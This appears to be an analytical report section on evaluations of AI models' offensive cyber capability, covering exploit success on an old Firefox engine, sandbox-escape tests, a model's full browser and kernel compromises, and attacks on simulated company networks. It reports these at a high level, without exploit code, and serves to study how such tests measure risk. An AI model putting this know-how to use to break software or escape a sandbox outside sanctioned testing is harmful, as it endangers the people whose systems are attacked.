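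The five models rank in the same order on Firefox 147 as they do by top scores on patched software. This is some evidence that exploiting an old release measures a skill that matters for current software. It is not strong evidence, because all five models come from one company and a generally better model would probably do better on both tests. There are also few top scores, and Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by a single target.

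Scores on Firefox 147 poorly predict how often a model succeeds on patched software. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of its attempts on the old release but got the top score on only about 2% of the patched targets. Some of this gap must come from having to find a flaw, and some from the choice of software. Many of the patched targets may also contain no flaw that anyone could fully exploit, so we don't know on what share of them a top score is possible.

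The last column suggests that an old release is easier to attack only partly because it lacks later fixes. The four strongest models crashed about four-fifths of the patched targets, so they could usually find some memory flaw even after the maintainers had fixed all the known ones. They differed much more in how often they could turn a flaw into control of the program. But these projects may be less well defended than a browser, and many of the crashes may be harmless.

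### What 98% on Firefox 147 leaves out

Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, whichever category it started from, so the 250 attempts are not 250 separate tests. Anthropic ran a second version without crashes from those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions, it used four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

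Sonnet 4.6 did better when the two most useful bugs were missing. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised those bugs as promising but could not exploit them. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly. This makes it hard to rank old releases by difficulty, because fixing two bugs could make a release harder for one model and easier for another.

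Memorization may also explain part of the rise in scores. The flaws became public when Mozilla fixed them in February 2026, so the training data of models that finished training later could have included descriptions of them. The test is also nearly useless for measuring further progress, because Mythos 5.1 failed only five attempts. That leaves almost no room for a better score from Mythos 5.2, which was released on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

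The most important limit is that the test covers only the JavaScript engine. It imitates one of Firefox's content processes, which handle web pages, but leaves out the process sandbox and the browser's other outer defences. A perfect score would not show that a model could take over a computer through Firefox 147.

Breaking the current browser takes three steps: finding a flaw, exploiting it and getting past the defences around the engine. A model's chance of completing the attack is *f* × *e* × *d*, where *f*, *e* and *d* are its chances of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones. The Firefox 147 test measures only *e*, and only for one set of known flaws. On that test, *e* rose from 8.8% with Opus 4.8 to 98% with Mythos 5.1. If *e* had risen as much for current flaws, and *f* and *d* had stayed the same, a complete attack would have become about 11 times as likely. But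 *e* could then hardly rise any further, so nearly all later progress would have to come from *f* and *d*, which the test does not measure.

A low *f* would also make a high *e* much less useful to an attacker. Mozilla has tried to make flaws harder to find by fixing them in bulk, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the number it fixed with AI's help that spring as unprecedented. Current versions therefore differ from Firefox 147 by far more than a few months of ordinary maintenance. Even so, EconoTimes reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox.

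### From a weaker build to the public release

External testers gave Mythos Preview the task of escaping from a sandbox. According to Anthropic's summary of their findings, the model was very good at this when it could use known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. Results on the weaker sandboxes alone would have been misleading about what the model could do to a well-maintained one. But this was an early snapshot of the model, and the testers thought it might have done better with a higher token limit.

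OpenAI's browser test is the closest public measurement of how much extra work a model needs to get from a weaker build to the real product. OpenAI gave Astra the browser's source code, builds and common research tools, and told it to find new flaws and use them to take over the browser. Security experts supervised the run for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

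Astra found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. Adapting the attack to the official stable release, which had mitigations the first build lacked, took another 12 hours. OpenAI describes the result as a full compromise of the browser, in which opening an HTML file was enough to run commands on the computer. This goes well beyond the Firefox 147 test, which leaves out the sandbox.

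Astra began work on the official release with a working attack and everything it had learned in the first 29 hours, so the 12 hours it then took don't measure how hard that release was to break from scratch. Starting with the official release might have taken more than 41 hours in total, or fewer if Astra spent some of its actual run on methods that worked only against the weaker build. The test was also a single run with one model and one browser, and a second run could have gone quite differently.

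The test also measured the effect of missing mitigations, not of age. Astra adapted an existing attack, so both builds presumably contained the flaws it used. An old release lacks fixes as well as mitigations. If Astra had broken a three-year-old version through a flaw that the maintainers had since removed, it might have had nothing to adapt and would have had to search for another way in. The extra work could then have been much closer to the first 29 hours than to the last 12. If the flaw had survived into the current release, as some do for many years, the extra work would have been more like what OpenAI measured.

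In the operating-system test, Astra attacked a hardened kernel and went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. The test included no weaker build, so the result does not measure the step from a weaker build to a hardened one. According to OpenAI's statement of 1 September, the attack combined several vulnerabilities, but according to its system card, Astra found several and used one of them to complete the attack.

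Results from AISI's simulated networks show that defences can have a much larger effect than they did in the browser test. According to AISI's findings in Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. A newer network, Doing Life, is similar but has some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model AISI had tested by then could complete it, although Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt. The defences reduced Opus 5's rate of complete attacks from 80% to zero, but their effect looks much smaller if the measure is how far its best attempt got. Both tests used whole networks rather than releases of one program, so they don't measure the effect of a program's age.

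### Two results on hardened targets

OpenAI concluded from its expert-led tests and its benchmarks that Astra met the Critical threshold, which requires attacks on hardened systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but both results can be correct.

OpenAI's tests show that Astra can break such targets, but not how often. OpenAI describes "several" evaluations on real targets and gives results for two, without saying whether Astra failed any of the others. Irregular ran a fixed set of challenges and counted the failures. Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, but a model with an independent 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about one time in five.

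The conditions in OpenAI's tests, including web access, subagents and 41 hours for the browser, also made success more likely. More time or more copies of the model might have turned some of Irregular's failures into successes, but nobody has published a test of this.

The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI is withholding the names and detailed configurations of its targets, and Irregular's report does not define "fully hardened". Astra's success in Irregular's browser challenge does not count as an attack on a fully hardened target, because the sandbox was off. In OpenAI's kernel attack, Astra already had an account on the machine when it started. An attacker with no access would have needed another exploit first.

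When software has fewer defences, evaluators can test the current version instead of drawing inferences from an old one. Irregular's benchmark uses current, off-the-shelf products, and Astra solved more than a third of the challenges. On a fully updated phone, for example, Astra found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them. Results on old releases are therefore most useful for targets whose current versions the model cannot yet break.
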